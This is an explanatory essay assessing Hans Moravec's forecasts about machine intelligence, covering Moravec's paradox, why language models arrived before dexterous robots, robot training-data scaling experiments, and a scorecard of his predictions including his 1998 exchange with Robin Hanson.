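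Moravec set no time limit for this test. NVIDIA's computers for robots first matched his estimate of the brain's computing power in 2022, and only at 8-bit precision. He did not expect human-level robots until 2040, so their absence in 2026 is no evidence against him. The household chores are harder to reconcile with his view, because he thought they needed only 5,000 MIPS, and Seegrid's warehouse robots already had that in 2007.

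## In what order were machine abilities expected to arrive?

Moravec predicted two different orders, sometimes in the same essay. In one, machines master reasoning long before they can see and move well, while in the other, robots learn to see and move first and to reason last. The two predictions are easier to reconcile than they seem, but neither has machines conversing fluently before they can clear a table.

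### The landscape of human abilities

In his 1998 paper on computer hardware, Moravec imagined a "landscape of human competence" in which higher ground stands for tasks people do better. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are mountain peaks. Advancing computers are like water slowly flooding this landscape. Moravec wrote that the water began to cover the lowlands around 1948, had reached the foothills by 1998 and, at the same rate, would cover the peaks by about 2048.

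Moravec's expected order depends entirely on how human ability varies from task to task. He treated a computer's potential as the same for every task, because a computer can run any program. Human abilities are uneven because people are strong at what mattered for survival over a long time and weak at everything else.

In a 1991 essay on universal robots, Moravec put rough numbers on the same idea. He rated the average computer of the time as a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and common sense. He also wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate a millionfold improvement takes forty years, so computers would have overtaken people at arithmetic around 1951 and would catch up in perception and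 movement around 2031. The first date is roughly right. The numbers are loose, and a millionfold shortage of common sense is hard to define, but the predicted order is clear.

### The paradox in *Mind Children*

Later writers named this contrast Moravec's paradox, after a passage in *Mind Children* that AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes in full. Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily reach an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Others had noticed this before him. Wikipedia's *Moravec's paradox* gives a similar remark by Marvin Minsky and quotes Allen Newell, another founder of AI, as already calling the idea a "myth" in 1983.

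The idea came from laboratory experience. In the early 1970s, MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed, while programs that only reasoned did their jobs about as well as first-year college students. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

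Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and people have not yet mastered it. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

That passage supports either order. If reasoning is a thin layer, a machine should be able to copy it early. But if the layer depends on what lies beneath it, a machine that copies only the layer will be of little use outside games and logic problems.

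### Why the robot plan put reasoning last

The robot plan follows the second line of thought, because robots begin to reason only in the plan's fourth and last generation. Yet the 1991 essay that sets out this plan also calls reasoning "much easier than perceiving and acting."

Moravec reconciled the two by pointing out that reasoning programs needed small amounts of clear, correct information that people had prepared for them. A medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Programmers could add everyday facts by hand, but each new fact can interact with all the others, and Moravec thought the number of combinations would overwhelm existing computers. Researchers on the Cyc project in Texas were trying anyway and expected to need more than 100 million statements.

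In his December 2000 article, Moravec described the symbols in reasoning programs as "meaningless unless interpreted by humans." In a medical program, for example, a person had to type in the patient's symptoms and then carry out the treatment. A monkey-level robot would not need this help. Its simulation of its surroundings would turn camera images into statements, such as "the knife is on the countertop," and turn decisions into movements. Engineers could then attach a reasoning program to the simulation.

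Moravec expected narrow reasoning to come first, then perception and movement, then broad reasoning once engineers had joined the two. He expected the conventional AI industry to keep improving reasoning programs while roboticists worked on perception, and in 1991 he thought those programs "should be quite superhuman" in forty years.

Moravec doubted that AI could start with reasoning and fill in the underlying abilities later. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he compared robot programs to muddy puddles that would deepen as long as people kept pouring, and asked whether anyone could fill a pool from the surface down. He expected reasoning programs to become more useful in the coming decades but still to lack comprehensive common sense, even of a purely verbal kind.

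### Both orders against events

| Ability | In the landscape | In the robot plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowlands | Not a stage | Machines far ahead since the mid-20th century |
| Chess | Foothills | Not a stage | World champion beaten in 1997 |
| Theorem proving | Foothills | Developed separately, joined to robots last | One open problem solved in 1996, some of the most famous in 2026 |
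| Getting around | Peak | First stage | Routine for taxis and warehouse vehicles, not in ordinary homes |
| Household work with hands | Peak | First stage | Demonstrations only |
| Conversation on any subject | Peak | Last stage | Close to or above most people on factual subjects |

Chess and theorem proving came before dexterity, as Moravec's landscape implies. But the landscape gives theorem proving a single height, though theorems vary widely in difficulty. EQP settled the Robbins question in 1996, and machines took another thirty years to reach the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than half the fifty years Moravec allowed for the water to rise from the foothills to the peaks.

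The arrival of conversational AI fits neither predicted order. The landscape places social interaction beside hand-eye coordination among its peaks, so machines should master both at about the same time. The robot plan puts household chores thirty years before broad reasoning. By the mid-2020s, language models could discuss almost anything, but no robot on general sale could tidy a kitchen.

Moravec expected machines to talk intelligently on any subject only after they had mastered the hardest human abilities, the highest peaks in his landscape. They came close to doing so on factual subjects while their hand-eye coordination was still well below human level. They certainly haven't mastered all of social interaction, another of the peaks. Language models still make odd mistakes about what other people know or expect, and a text chat involves no faces, gestures or awkward silences.

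In an April 2026 interview, given after many years of public silence, Moravec said this had surprised him. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells the interview in Chinese. He thought AI was broadly on track, but he had not expected neural networks to pass the Turing test, and certainly not overnight. In 1991 he had listed neural nets among the well-publicised fads of the previous decade. He now spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT. He says his household's latest robot vacuum is the first to do what he had expected of one in the 1980s.

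### Was a body supposed to be necessary?

Gwern's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), written for an interview with him, asks whether the success of AI without a body invalidates Moravec's core thesis. A revised list on the same page, suggested by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, includes the question of whether he thought that human-level intelligence required a body or only that robotics was the practical way to reach it.

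His published texts support the practical reading. In 1991 he wrote that he felt the "fastest progress on the hardest problems" would come from robotics, which is a claim about speed. In 2000 he accepted that existing computers might be able to run programs that implemented humanlike intelligence in a highly abstract way, but he suspected that writing them would be superhumanly difficult. He preferred the robot route because evolution had already taken it, so it needed no great theoretical insight.

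Moravec expected a machine to connect words with everyday facts through a working model of its physical surroundings, built up over several generations of robots. He did not claim that minds need bodies, but language models contradict his forecast of the route, because they learned many of those facts from text and pictures. They can read a patient's own description of an illness without a practitioner to translate it into symbols, and they can tell that a bicycle does not need antibiotics. The other half of the connection Moravec described, from decisions back to physical action, is still mostly missing, so a person still has to give the injection.

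### What "reasoning" meant

The word "reasoning" has also changed its meaning, which makes Moravec's landscape look more successful than it was. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for machines, he had in mind programs that searched through formal statements in a small, fully specified world. *Mind Children* praised STRIPS, a 1970s planning program that worked out problems such as how to stack blocks. EQP was a program of the same kind.

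A "reasoning model" in 2026 is a language model, so it can work on a proof, a contract or a holiday plan without anyone first putting the problem into logical form. In Moravec's terms this is broad reasoning, which he expected to arrive last, around 2040. Anyone who says today that reasoning came before dexterity, as Moravec predicted, is misapplying his sentence about STRIPS to this broader ability.

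The recent mathematical proofs can count for or against his forecast. The systems that produced them are close to the superhuman reasoning programs he predicted in 1991 for about 2031, and they arrived a few years early. But they were built on general language models, whereas he expected the reasoning programs to stay within formal domains until robots gave them access to the world.

### Has anyone tested the paradox?

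In the January 2026 AI as Normal Technology essay, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one rating against the other. If the paradox holds, the plot should slope downward. A fair sample is hard to choose because AI researchers talk mostly about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing soccer, or hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web.

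That leaves out a great many tasks. Playing tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and programmers automate thousands of other dull tasks without remarking on them. Predicting stock prices or hit songs is hard for both. If there were 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, knowing that a task is easy for people would not help predict whether it is easy for a machine. But if the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both were left out, every remaining task would fit the paradox.

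The visual tests that Rasheed and colleagues gave to leading models allow a rough check of Moravec's paradox. We compared GPT-6 Astra's scores with people's on nine of these tasks earlier, and the correlation between them is about +0.4, whereas the paradox implies a clearly negative one. Without the microscope test, on which the model did extremely badly, the correlation is about −0.1. Nine tasks are very few, and all involve vision, so they leave out the contrast with movement that Moravec cared about most, but they do show how little of the pattern may remain when someone else picks the tasks.

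*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the bias to memory instead of research agendas. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a champion chess program that cannot pick up a pawn is an easy example to recall. One commenter complains that the modern version of the paradox makes people complacent by suggesting that humans and machines will keep complementary strengths. The commenter points out that human-computer teams beat computers alone at chess for only a short period, and that nobody built carriages drawn by a horse and an engine together.

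Narayanan's other criticisms are less convincing. He writes that people no longer cite computer vision as an example of the paradox because deep learning solved it in about 2012, but deep learning had only solved labelling photographs. On visual puzzles like those made for children, the best model in January 2026 scored about half as high as adults, which very nearly matches what Moravec said in 1988.

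He also argues that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, and AI reasons well only in closed domains with quick, accurate feedback. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are consistent with the point about feedback. But the claim that open-ended reasoning needs common sense is close to Moravec's own reason for putting broad reasoning last, so it counts much more against the popular slogan than against the robot plan. Fluent language models are hard to reconcile with either the slogan or the plan.

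### A narrower version

Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* defends a narrower version of the idea, limited to tasks for which the brain has highly optimised algorithms and the body has supporting hardware, such as eyes and ears. These tasks have to be old in evolutionary terms, because natural selection works slowly. Not all of the brain's algorithms are better than a computer's. Many language models, for example, can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do.

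Most of Narayanan's counterexamples do not refute this version. Tic-tac-toe and the stock market are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people handle them, so this version makes no prediction about either. It also accounts for conversation better than Moravec's landscape did. Social life is tens of millions of years old, but language is much younger, and someone who set the landscape's heights strictly by age would have put talking well below walking and grasping.

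However, the narrower claim predicts less. It gives a reason to expect machines to have trouble with abilities that evolved long ago, but it does not rank those abilities, and they have not arrived together. Machines matched people at labelling objects in photographs in 2015, although recognising objects is an ancient ability. Robots are still bad at manipulating objects by hand, even though that ability evolved later than sight.

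## Why did language and reasoning arrive before dexterous robots?

Language and reasoning came first mainly because people had already written down many of their thoughts, while almost nobody had recorded how they move their hands. This explanation has the most experimental support, since robots with unchanged hardware improve steadily as researchers train them on more recordings of hands at work. But nobody has enough recordings yet to know whether training on them would be sufficient, and weak robot hands, costly failures and smaller budgets probably also delayed dexterous robots.

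### The data gap

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so it can train on web pages as they are. A robot model has to learn which movement to make in response to what its cameras show. It needs recordings that pair camera images with movements, and the web contains hardly any.

The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images that train a large model. He did not show his calculation, but Kimi K2's training text gives a similar figure. It held about 12 trillion words, which would take 95,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without stopping.

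Goldberg compared this with about one year of robot data, the largest collection he knew of. Its makers gathered it by remote operation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he complained that eight hours of this work yields only eight hours of data. At one year of data per year, he joked, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

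That rate has already risen a great deal, mostly because researchers have started recording people instead of robots. For *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected over 10,000 hours with hand-held grippers. Others put cameras on people's heads and use software to estimate the position of their hands. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used 20,854 hours of such video, and *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 50,000. Two robot companies have reported much larger datasets. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes 270,000 hours in November 2025, and by April 2026 the company's *GEN-1* had half a million, from devices that people wear while they work. In August, Dyna Robotics announced a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video.

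The table converts these to years of non-stop playback. The first two rows are public collections of robot data, with sizes from *OpenWAM*.

| Collection | Source of the movements | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Robots | 1,911 | 0.2 |
| AgiBot World Beta | Robots | 2,976 | 0.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | People with hand-held grippers | over 10,000 | over 1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | People on video | 20,854 | 2.4 |
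| Ma and colleagues | People on video | 50,000 | 5.7 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | People with wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics | People on video | over 1 million | 114 |
| Text and images for a large model (Goldberg) | | 877 million | 100,000 |

If recordings of people count as robot training data, the gap has shrunk from a factor of 100,000 to about 900. Taking a lifetime as thirty years of waking life, or about 175,000 hours, Dyna's video amounts to about six lifetimes of watching hands. Kimi K2 was trained on 36,000 lifetimes' worth of words.

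Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose package-sorting machines had logged 22 years of data by 2025. He did not count this data towards closing the gap, presumably because it comes from one narrow job, whereas a general-purpose robot needs varied data as well as a lot of it.

### Do robots improve with more data?

If a lack of data holds robots back, adding data should improve their performance when everything else stays the same. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) found this pattern across 327 papers, but those papers used different robots and tasks. The 2026 experiments are more informative because each one varies the amount of data and keeps the robot fixed.

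Zheng and colleagues tested a robot with 22-joint hands on five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a tight deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. They first trained models on different amounts of human video, then trained each model on up to 100 remotely operated demonstrations per task. The average completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

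They also measured how well each model predicted human hand movements that it had not seen. The average squared error L fell along an almost perfect line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where D is the amount of video in thousands of hours. (The paper gives D in hours, but then the error would become negative at about 3,000 hours.) Every doubling of the data cuts the error by about 0.002. With these rounded figures, the error would reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the line must flatten before then.

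Ma and colleagues tested models on 50 two-armed tasks in simulation. After training on human video, each model learned from 50 demonstrations per task at a plain, uncluttered table. The researchers then changed the background, and in a harder test also changed the lighting and table height and added clutter. The results table lists the models' success rates alongside Zheng and colleagues' completion scores and Dyna's scores on 14 tasks, which come from *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

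| Hours of human video | Zheng and colleagues | Ma and colleagues, new backgrounds | Ma and colleagues, everything changed | Dyna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 29.2% | 7.7% | |
| 100 | | 49.1% | 21.5% | |
| 1,000 | 30% | | | 20% |
| 5,000 | | 62.4% | 32.2% | |
| 10,000 | | | | 28% |
| 20,000 | 71% | | | |
| 50,000 | | 73.2% | 42.9% | |
| 100,000 | | | | 45% |
| 1 million | | | | 53% |

Every column rises, though the columns can't be compared because their tasks and scoring differ. But at the plain table, Ma and colleagues' robot succeeded about 88 percent of the time with or without human video. The video helped it cope with unfamiliar conditions, which is what a home robot most needs to do.

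Improvement is slow, though. In Ma and colleagues' hardest test, success rises about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in video. If that continued to Goldberg's 100,000 years, success would reach about 77 percent, still below the score at the plain table. Better models and more demonstrations would presumably help, and extending a straight line over four more factors of ten is unreliable. Single tasks can also improve abruptly. Dyna's robot never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours of video or less, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million.

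Companies that sell robot models produced several of these results, and most of the tasks are tabletop tasks. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because a university-led group and two companies found it with different robots.

### Which recordings help?

Recordings of people can be better than robot data for training robots. Ma and colleagues compared equal amounts of each. With 100 hours, robot data did slightly better under changed conditions. With 5,000 hours, human video scored 52.3 percent against new backgrounds, compared with 45.6 percent for robot data, and even 1,000 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot data. People work in more varied places than robots and waste less time.

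*HumanEgo* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. A robot trained on half an hour of recordings of people serving bread succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent when the same model was trained on half an hour of remote operation. The recordings of people had smoother motion and less idle time.

Ordinary video may be much less useful for training robots than video with measured hand positions. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, enough to close a third of the gap, but he doubts that it can do so because software cannot recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. Ma and colleagues tested how much those movements matter by training two models on the same 1,000 hours of video. One only predicted what the video would show next, while the other also predicted hand movements for about half of the footage. Against new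 backgrounds, the first model succeeded 13.0 percent of the time and the second 34.8 percent. Further training on the video alone brought almost no improvement.

*DreamDojo* (2026), which learns from 44,000 hours of human video, also names the shortage of movement labels as an obstacle, but Dyna says its model learned from video alone. Both results could be right, since Dyna had a thousand times as much footage as Ma and colleagues used in this test. If Dyna's approach holds up, the supply of usable data is far larger than it looked in 2025.

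### Did evolution make movement harder?

If Moravec's evolutionary explanation is right, children are born with much of the machinery for using their hands, while engineers have to build it from scratch.

Children learn from much less data. By age four, a child has been awake for about 17,500 hours and can pick up almost anything light enough to lift. Ma and colleagues' robot had 50,000 hours of video and failed more than half the time when its surroundings changed. A lack of data therefore cannot fully explain the difference.

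But people also learn language from far less data than machines do, and language evolved recently. Robots don't seem to be doing worse than language models did with a similar number of human lifetimes of training, as they should be if movement were especially hard to learn. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, learned from roughly 800 million words, or two to three lifetimes of language. A year later, GPT-2 learned from about 7 billion, or about 20 lifetimes. Neither could hold a sensible conversation. The best robot models are at a similar stage, with three to six lifetimes of recorded movement, and they can already fold boxes. This is only a rough comparison, because an hour of video is hardly the same as an hour of reading, but it gives no sign that movement is harder to learn than language.

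The order in which robots acquired their skills is a bigger problem for the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked hundreds of millions of years before any of them used tools, so walking should have been harder to engineer than tool use, but robots learned to walk first. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained a single program to walk in about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then controlled real robots without further training.

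The human genome also has little room to store detailed skills. It holds about 750 megabytes of information, while one of Generalist's models, with 7 billion parameters, takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Children must therefore inherit something compact, more like a good way of learning than a library of movements. A good way of learning would help them with language too, so it does not explain why machines managed language first.

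### Simulation works better for legs than for hands

Walking came early because developers could generate the data for it in simulation. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without damage, on thousands of terrains, and a program that can walk on all of them can usually walk on a real floor. Goldberg accepts that this works for walking, flying and even backflips.

One view is that simulation is unreliable for training robots to handle objects. A grasp depends on tiny deformations in the object and on friction from surface roughness too fine to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A simulation can look realistic and still get these details wrong, so a robot that practises in it learns habits that fail on real objects.

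Some researchers hope to overcome the errors in simulated physics by varying the simulation. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything* describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling tasks. A robot that has practised under many slightly wrong versions of physics should treat the real one as another variation. OpenAI's block-turning hand showed in 2018 that this can work for one object, but it has not yet worked for the range of objects in a kitchen.

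If simulation were good enough, the data gap would mostly disappear, and so would much of the cost of trial and error.

### Checking and retrying

Reinforcement learning suits proofs and programs because a computer can check each attempt in seconds. A robot's attempts at a physical task take minutes, someone usually has to put the objects back, and some of the objects break.

The OpenAI agents that settled the Navier–Stokes question sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours. A robot that took three minutes per attempt, including the reset, would make 1,760 attempts in that time. Rivière and Denain (2026) report in *Where Autonomy Works* that the Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation to compare robot models.

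Automatic checking explains much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where models improved fastest once a program could mark their practice answers. It does not explain progress in conversation, because GPT-3 became fluent by predicting text alone, and no program can mark a chat as right or wrong. So automatic checking probably widened reasoning's lead over robotics without creating it.

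Simulated chores are also easy to check and retry, since the computer records where every plate is. Robots still do badly at them, as the BEHAVIOR challenge showed. On a separate set of 42 simulated tasks, none of the models that Ma and colleagues compared succeeded more than 18 percent of the time on average. Easy retries are not enough by themselves, although developers may not have used them as heavily here as they do in mathematics.

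Real robots can also learn from practice, which Generalist credits for part of GEN-1's progress. The model needed about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99 percent success at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. Its predecessor averaged 64 percent on these tasks, and a model with no earlier training averaged 19 percent. Generalist also changed the model, the training data and the amount of computing between versions, so the figures do not measure how much practice contributed.

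### What can robot hands do when a person controls them?

The limits of robot bodies may also help explain why dexterous robots came later. A human hand has about two dozen independent movements and roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026). Some robot hands have even more joints, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But no robot hand combines strength, sensitivity and reliability as well as a human hand, and the tiny sensors do not survive heavy use.

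Brooks considers touch the most important factor. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because video does not record what fingers feel. He cites an experiment in which a woman with numbed fingertips took nearly four times as long as usual to light a match.

Remote operation can test whether a robot is limited by its body or its control. A robot limited by its body should fail even when a person operates it, so if the person succeeds at a task, the body is good enough for that task and the limit is the control.

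People can do a great deal when they control robots themselves. Operators recorded demonstrations of all five of Zheng and colleagues' tasks, including the cards and the syringe, wearing gloves that sent their finger movements to the robot's 22-joint hands. People also recorded the demonstrations for the BEHAVIOR challenge, using the same simulated body that the winning program controlled poorly. Surgeons have operated on millions of patients with da Vinci robots, most of which gave them no sense of touch.

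So control is the larger problem for these tasks. Zheng and colleagues' finished model also worked without touch, using three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, which counts against the claim that dexterity requires touch. The match experiment is consistent with this, because the woman eventually lit the match.

The test has limits. Researchers choose tasks that their operators can do, so the successes are weak evidence about the tasks they left out. Operators are also slow. 1X's NEO robot took minutes to load a few items into a dishwasher even with a person controlling it. The hand may have been the problem, or the operator may have struggled with delay, a poor view and no sense of touch, all of which Generalist lists as weaknesses of remote operation. Generalist also reports that GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations and folds a box in 12 seconds, where earlier models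 took 34. An operator's performance therefore shows only the minimum that the body can do.

A short demonstration also doesn't show how well a robot hand withstands wear. A hand that can operate a syringe a hundred times may fail after a month of washing dishes. Better control will not solve this problem, so hardware could become the main obstacle once robots leave the laboratory.

A lack of data is also part of why touch is hard for robots. Video from a head-mounted camera shows a hand unscrewing a cap but not how hard it squeezes. Hardly anyone has recorded those forces, so even a robot whose fingertips could sense touch perfectly would have very little to learn from.

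### Speed and reliability

A glass that slips from a robot's grip falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second produces only five in that time, but people rarely mind waiting several seconds for a reply in a conversation.

The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) lists delay and computing requirements among the field's main challenges, along with scarce data and unexpected failures, but does not measure how much each one matters.

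Developers avoid most of the delay by using smaller models and planning several movements at once. Ma and colleagues' model plans 32 small steps and carries out 24 of them before it looks again. If each step lasts a thirtieth of a second, as in the training video, the robot acts for 0.8 seconds without looking. It could not catch a slipping glass, but it completes most of its simulated tasks at the plain table. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. They think a bigger problem than speed is that robots rarely cope with new objects and places without retraining.

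Errors also accumulate. If each step of a 50-step chore succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot completes the whole chore without error only 61 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is 95 percent. A robot can correct some of its mistakes, but it can't undo others, such as breaking a plate.

The need for speed and reliability cannot be the main reason dexterous robots came last. The best counterexample is driverless taxis, which have to react quickly and can kill someone if they make a mistake, but carry passengers every day. Robots that do laundry are not on general sale, even though they could safely work far more slowly.

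Part of language's apparent lead over dexterous robots comes from a lower standard of reliability. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten can still be useful, because the reader can ignore a bad answer or ask again, but a household robot that breaks one plate in ten is useless.

### Money and computing power

Epoch AI finds that the largest models for handling objects typically use about 1 percent of the training compute of the leading models in other fields. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, took 6.1 × 10^22 operations to train. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.5, from June 2025, took 5.8 × 10^23, about 1.5 percent of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. At Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, a brain would take about two-thirds of a 30-year lifetime to perform as many operations as π0.5's training, and about six such lifetimes to match GR00T-N1.5's.

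Even 1 percent may overstate the share of computing that goes into movement, because many robot models start from an existing language or vision model and their totals include the computing used to train it. Epoch AI lists the same total, 2.5 × 10^24 operations, for PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 robot system, and for PaLM, the language model inside it.

Epoch AI concludes that computing power does not seem to be the obstacle for robots. A laboratory that can afford a leading language model can also afford a robot model a hundred times larger than today's, but presumably does not build one because it lacks the recordings to train it on.

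Generalist instead suggests that physical skill needs more computing than abstract reasoning before it appears at all, and links this to Moravec's paradox. When Generalist trained models of several sizes, the one with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. Language researchers had seen the same stalling in models of only about 10 million parameters. The experiment shows that small models cannot absorb 270,000 hours of movement, but it doesn't show that dexterity needs more computing than reasoning, because 7 billion parameters is still far fewer than the leading language models have.

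Data still seems to limit robotics, although the company says in the same announcement that it no longer does. In the company's own results, performance was still rising with more data, and the company nearly doubled its collection in the next five months.

Investment is harder to compare. Brooks wrote in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) that large technology companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on each field. He based the estimate for humanoids partly on which companies were trying to hire his employees. If he is even roughly right, robotics is well funded now, though it may not have been when language models took off.

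Brooks also points out that robot developers have to pay people to produce data, whereas developers of language models found theirs already online. At $20 an hour, 100,000 years of operating robots remotely would cost about $17.5 billion in wages and take 440,000 people working full-time for a year. The robots would cost billions more. The total is huge but within reach of the largest companies, so the data gap looks more like an expense that nobody has yet paid than a natural limit.

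### Can better language models control robots?

Progress in language models has helped robots plan, but robots need more than understanding to carry out a plan. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) explains how PaLM-SayCan divides the work. A language model proposes sensible next steps for cleaning up a spill, such as picking up a sponge. It has no information about the robot's arm, so a second model estimates whether the robot can do each step from its current position. The robot then takes a step that is both useful and feasible.

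*How frontier AI models could leapfrog* argues that this is why new language models have rarely produced better robots. Robot developers use small vision-language models to understand commands and recognise objects, and those models are already good enough for the job. A model with stronger reasoning adds little if the robot still can't grip objects reliably.

This supports the data explanation over any explanation that robots lacked general intelligence. The data explanation may not stay true, because GPT-6.2 Astra's partial success with a simulated humanoid suggests that some control of movement now comes with general ability.

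### Comparing driving, walking and handling objects

Robots have not made equal progress at everything physical, and the differences help to separate the explanations.

| | Driving | Walking | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress by 2026 | Routine taxi service | Works on many robots | Reliable only for simple, repeated jobs |
| Training data | Cars record it as people drive | Simulation produces it | Scarce until 2025 |
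| Age of the skill in evolution | Getting around is ancient | Ancient | More recent |
| Cheap practice | Partly, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | Simulation often misleads |
| Body | An ordinary car is enough | Good enough | Well below a human hand |
| Cost of a mistake | Very high | Usually a fall | From a dropped sock to a broken plate |

The evolutionary explanation fits worst, because machines acquired the oldest skills first. The demand for reliability also fits badly, because driving has the strictest standard and is the furthest along. The amount of data and the quality of the body both fit well in every column. This comparison cannot separate the two, because the skill with the least data also needs the most complicated body.

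The scaling experiments are better evidence because they hold the body fixed. Zheng and colleagues' robot more than doubled its score with the same hands as the amount of training video increased, so data was limiting what those hands could do, whatever the hands' faults. The reverse experiment, with better hands and the same data, is hard to run because demonstrations for the old hands do not fit the new ones.

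Data and money are still hard to separate as explanations, because recordings cost money and investors wait for results. Data is also hard to separate from checking, because a simulation good enough to provide either would provide both.

The next few years of scaling should make the cause clearer. If robots level off well below what a remote operator can do with the same hands, the recordings lack something important, and touch, Brooks's answer, would be the first thing to try. If they level off only once they match the operator, the hands are probably the limit.

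## Does a forecast count as right if its date held but its mechanism did not?

Forecasters deserve credit for what their reasoning led them to expect. Moravec reasoned correctly that computers would be cheap and very fast in the 2020s and that AI needed far more computing power than most of his colleagues thought. But his reasoning did not lead him to expect machines that could converse fluently and prove famous theorems in the same decade, so their arrival supports his theory less than it seems to.

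The forecast has six parts, which can succeed or fail separately.

| Part | What Moravec expected | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware date | 100 million MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s | Right, for the arithmetic that AI uses |
| Brain estimate | 10^14 operations a second | Near later estimates, partly by luck |
| Limit on AI | Computing power sets the pace | Broadly right, though better algorithms now contribute about half |
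| Who would pay | Buyers of cheap machines, then a robot industry | Wrong about the buyers and the product |
| How minds would be built | Engineers design specialised parts, starting with robots | Mostly wrong |
| Human-level ability | By 2040 | Not yet due, but abilities came in an order he did not expect |

### The exchange with Robin Hanson

Hanson challenged Moravec's claim about computing power almost at once, in March 1998. Moravec had argued that AI stood still for thirty years because the typical researcher's machine stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical machine or the fastest one. If it depended on the typical machine, he pointed out, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine had been, since some AI laboratories had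 owned exotic computers such as the Connection Machine.

Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a real supercomputer and that the exotic ones were hard to use. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but communication delays held it to about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. Moving all the equipment from 99 percent of AI laboratories to the other 1 percent would have given those researchers 100 times the computing power, which he equated with about seven years of progress. But he thought the political fallout would have cut the field's funding by 90 percent.

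Hanson objected that after a 90 percent cut in researchers, those who remained would each have had ten times as much computing power. That would have put them about three years ahead if computing power doubles annually. He asked whether Moravec endorsed such a cut.

Moravec replied with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the price of computing halves every year, and full human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

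| Researchers | Computing power each, in workstations | Year of full AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

In the last case each researcher has a supercomputer costing $10 million a year. Moravec left the fired researchers' salaries unspent. Spending that money on computers too would bring the date forward by about another year.

He did not believe the last row. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many advances depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets." He also expected an affordable version to take several more years, since few jobs would justify an AI that cost $10 million a year to run.

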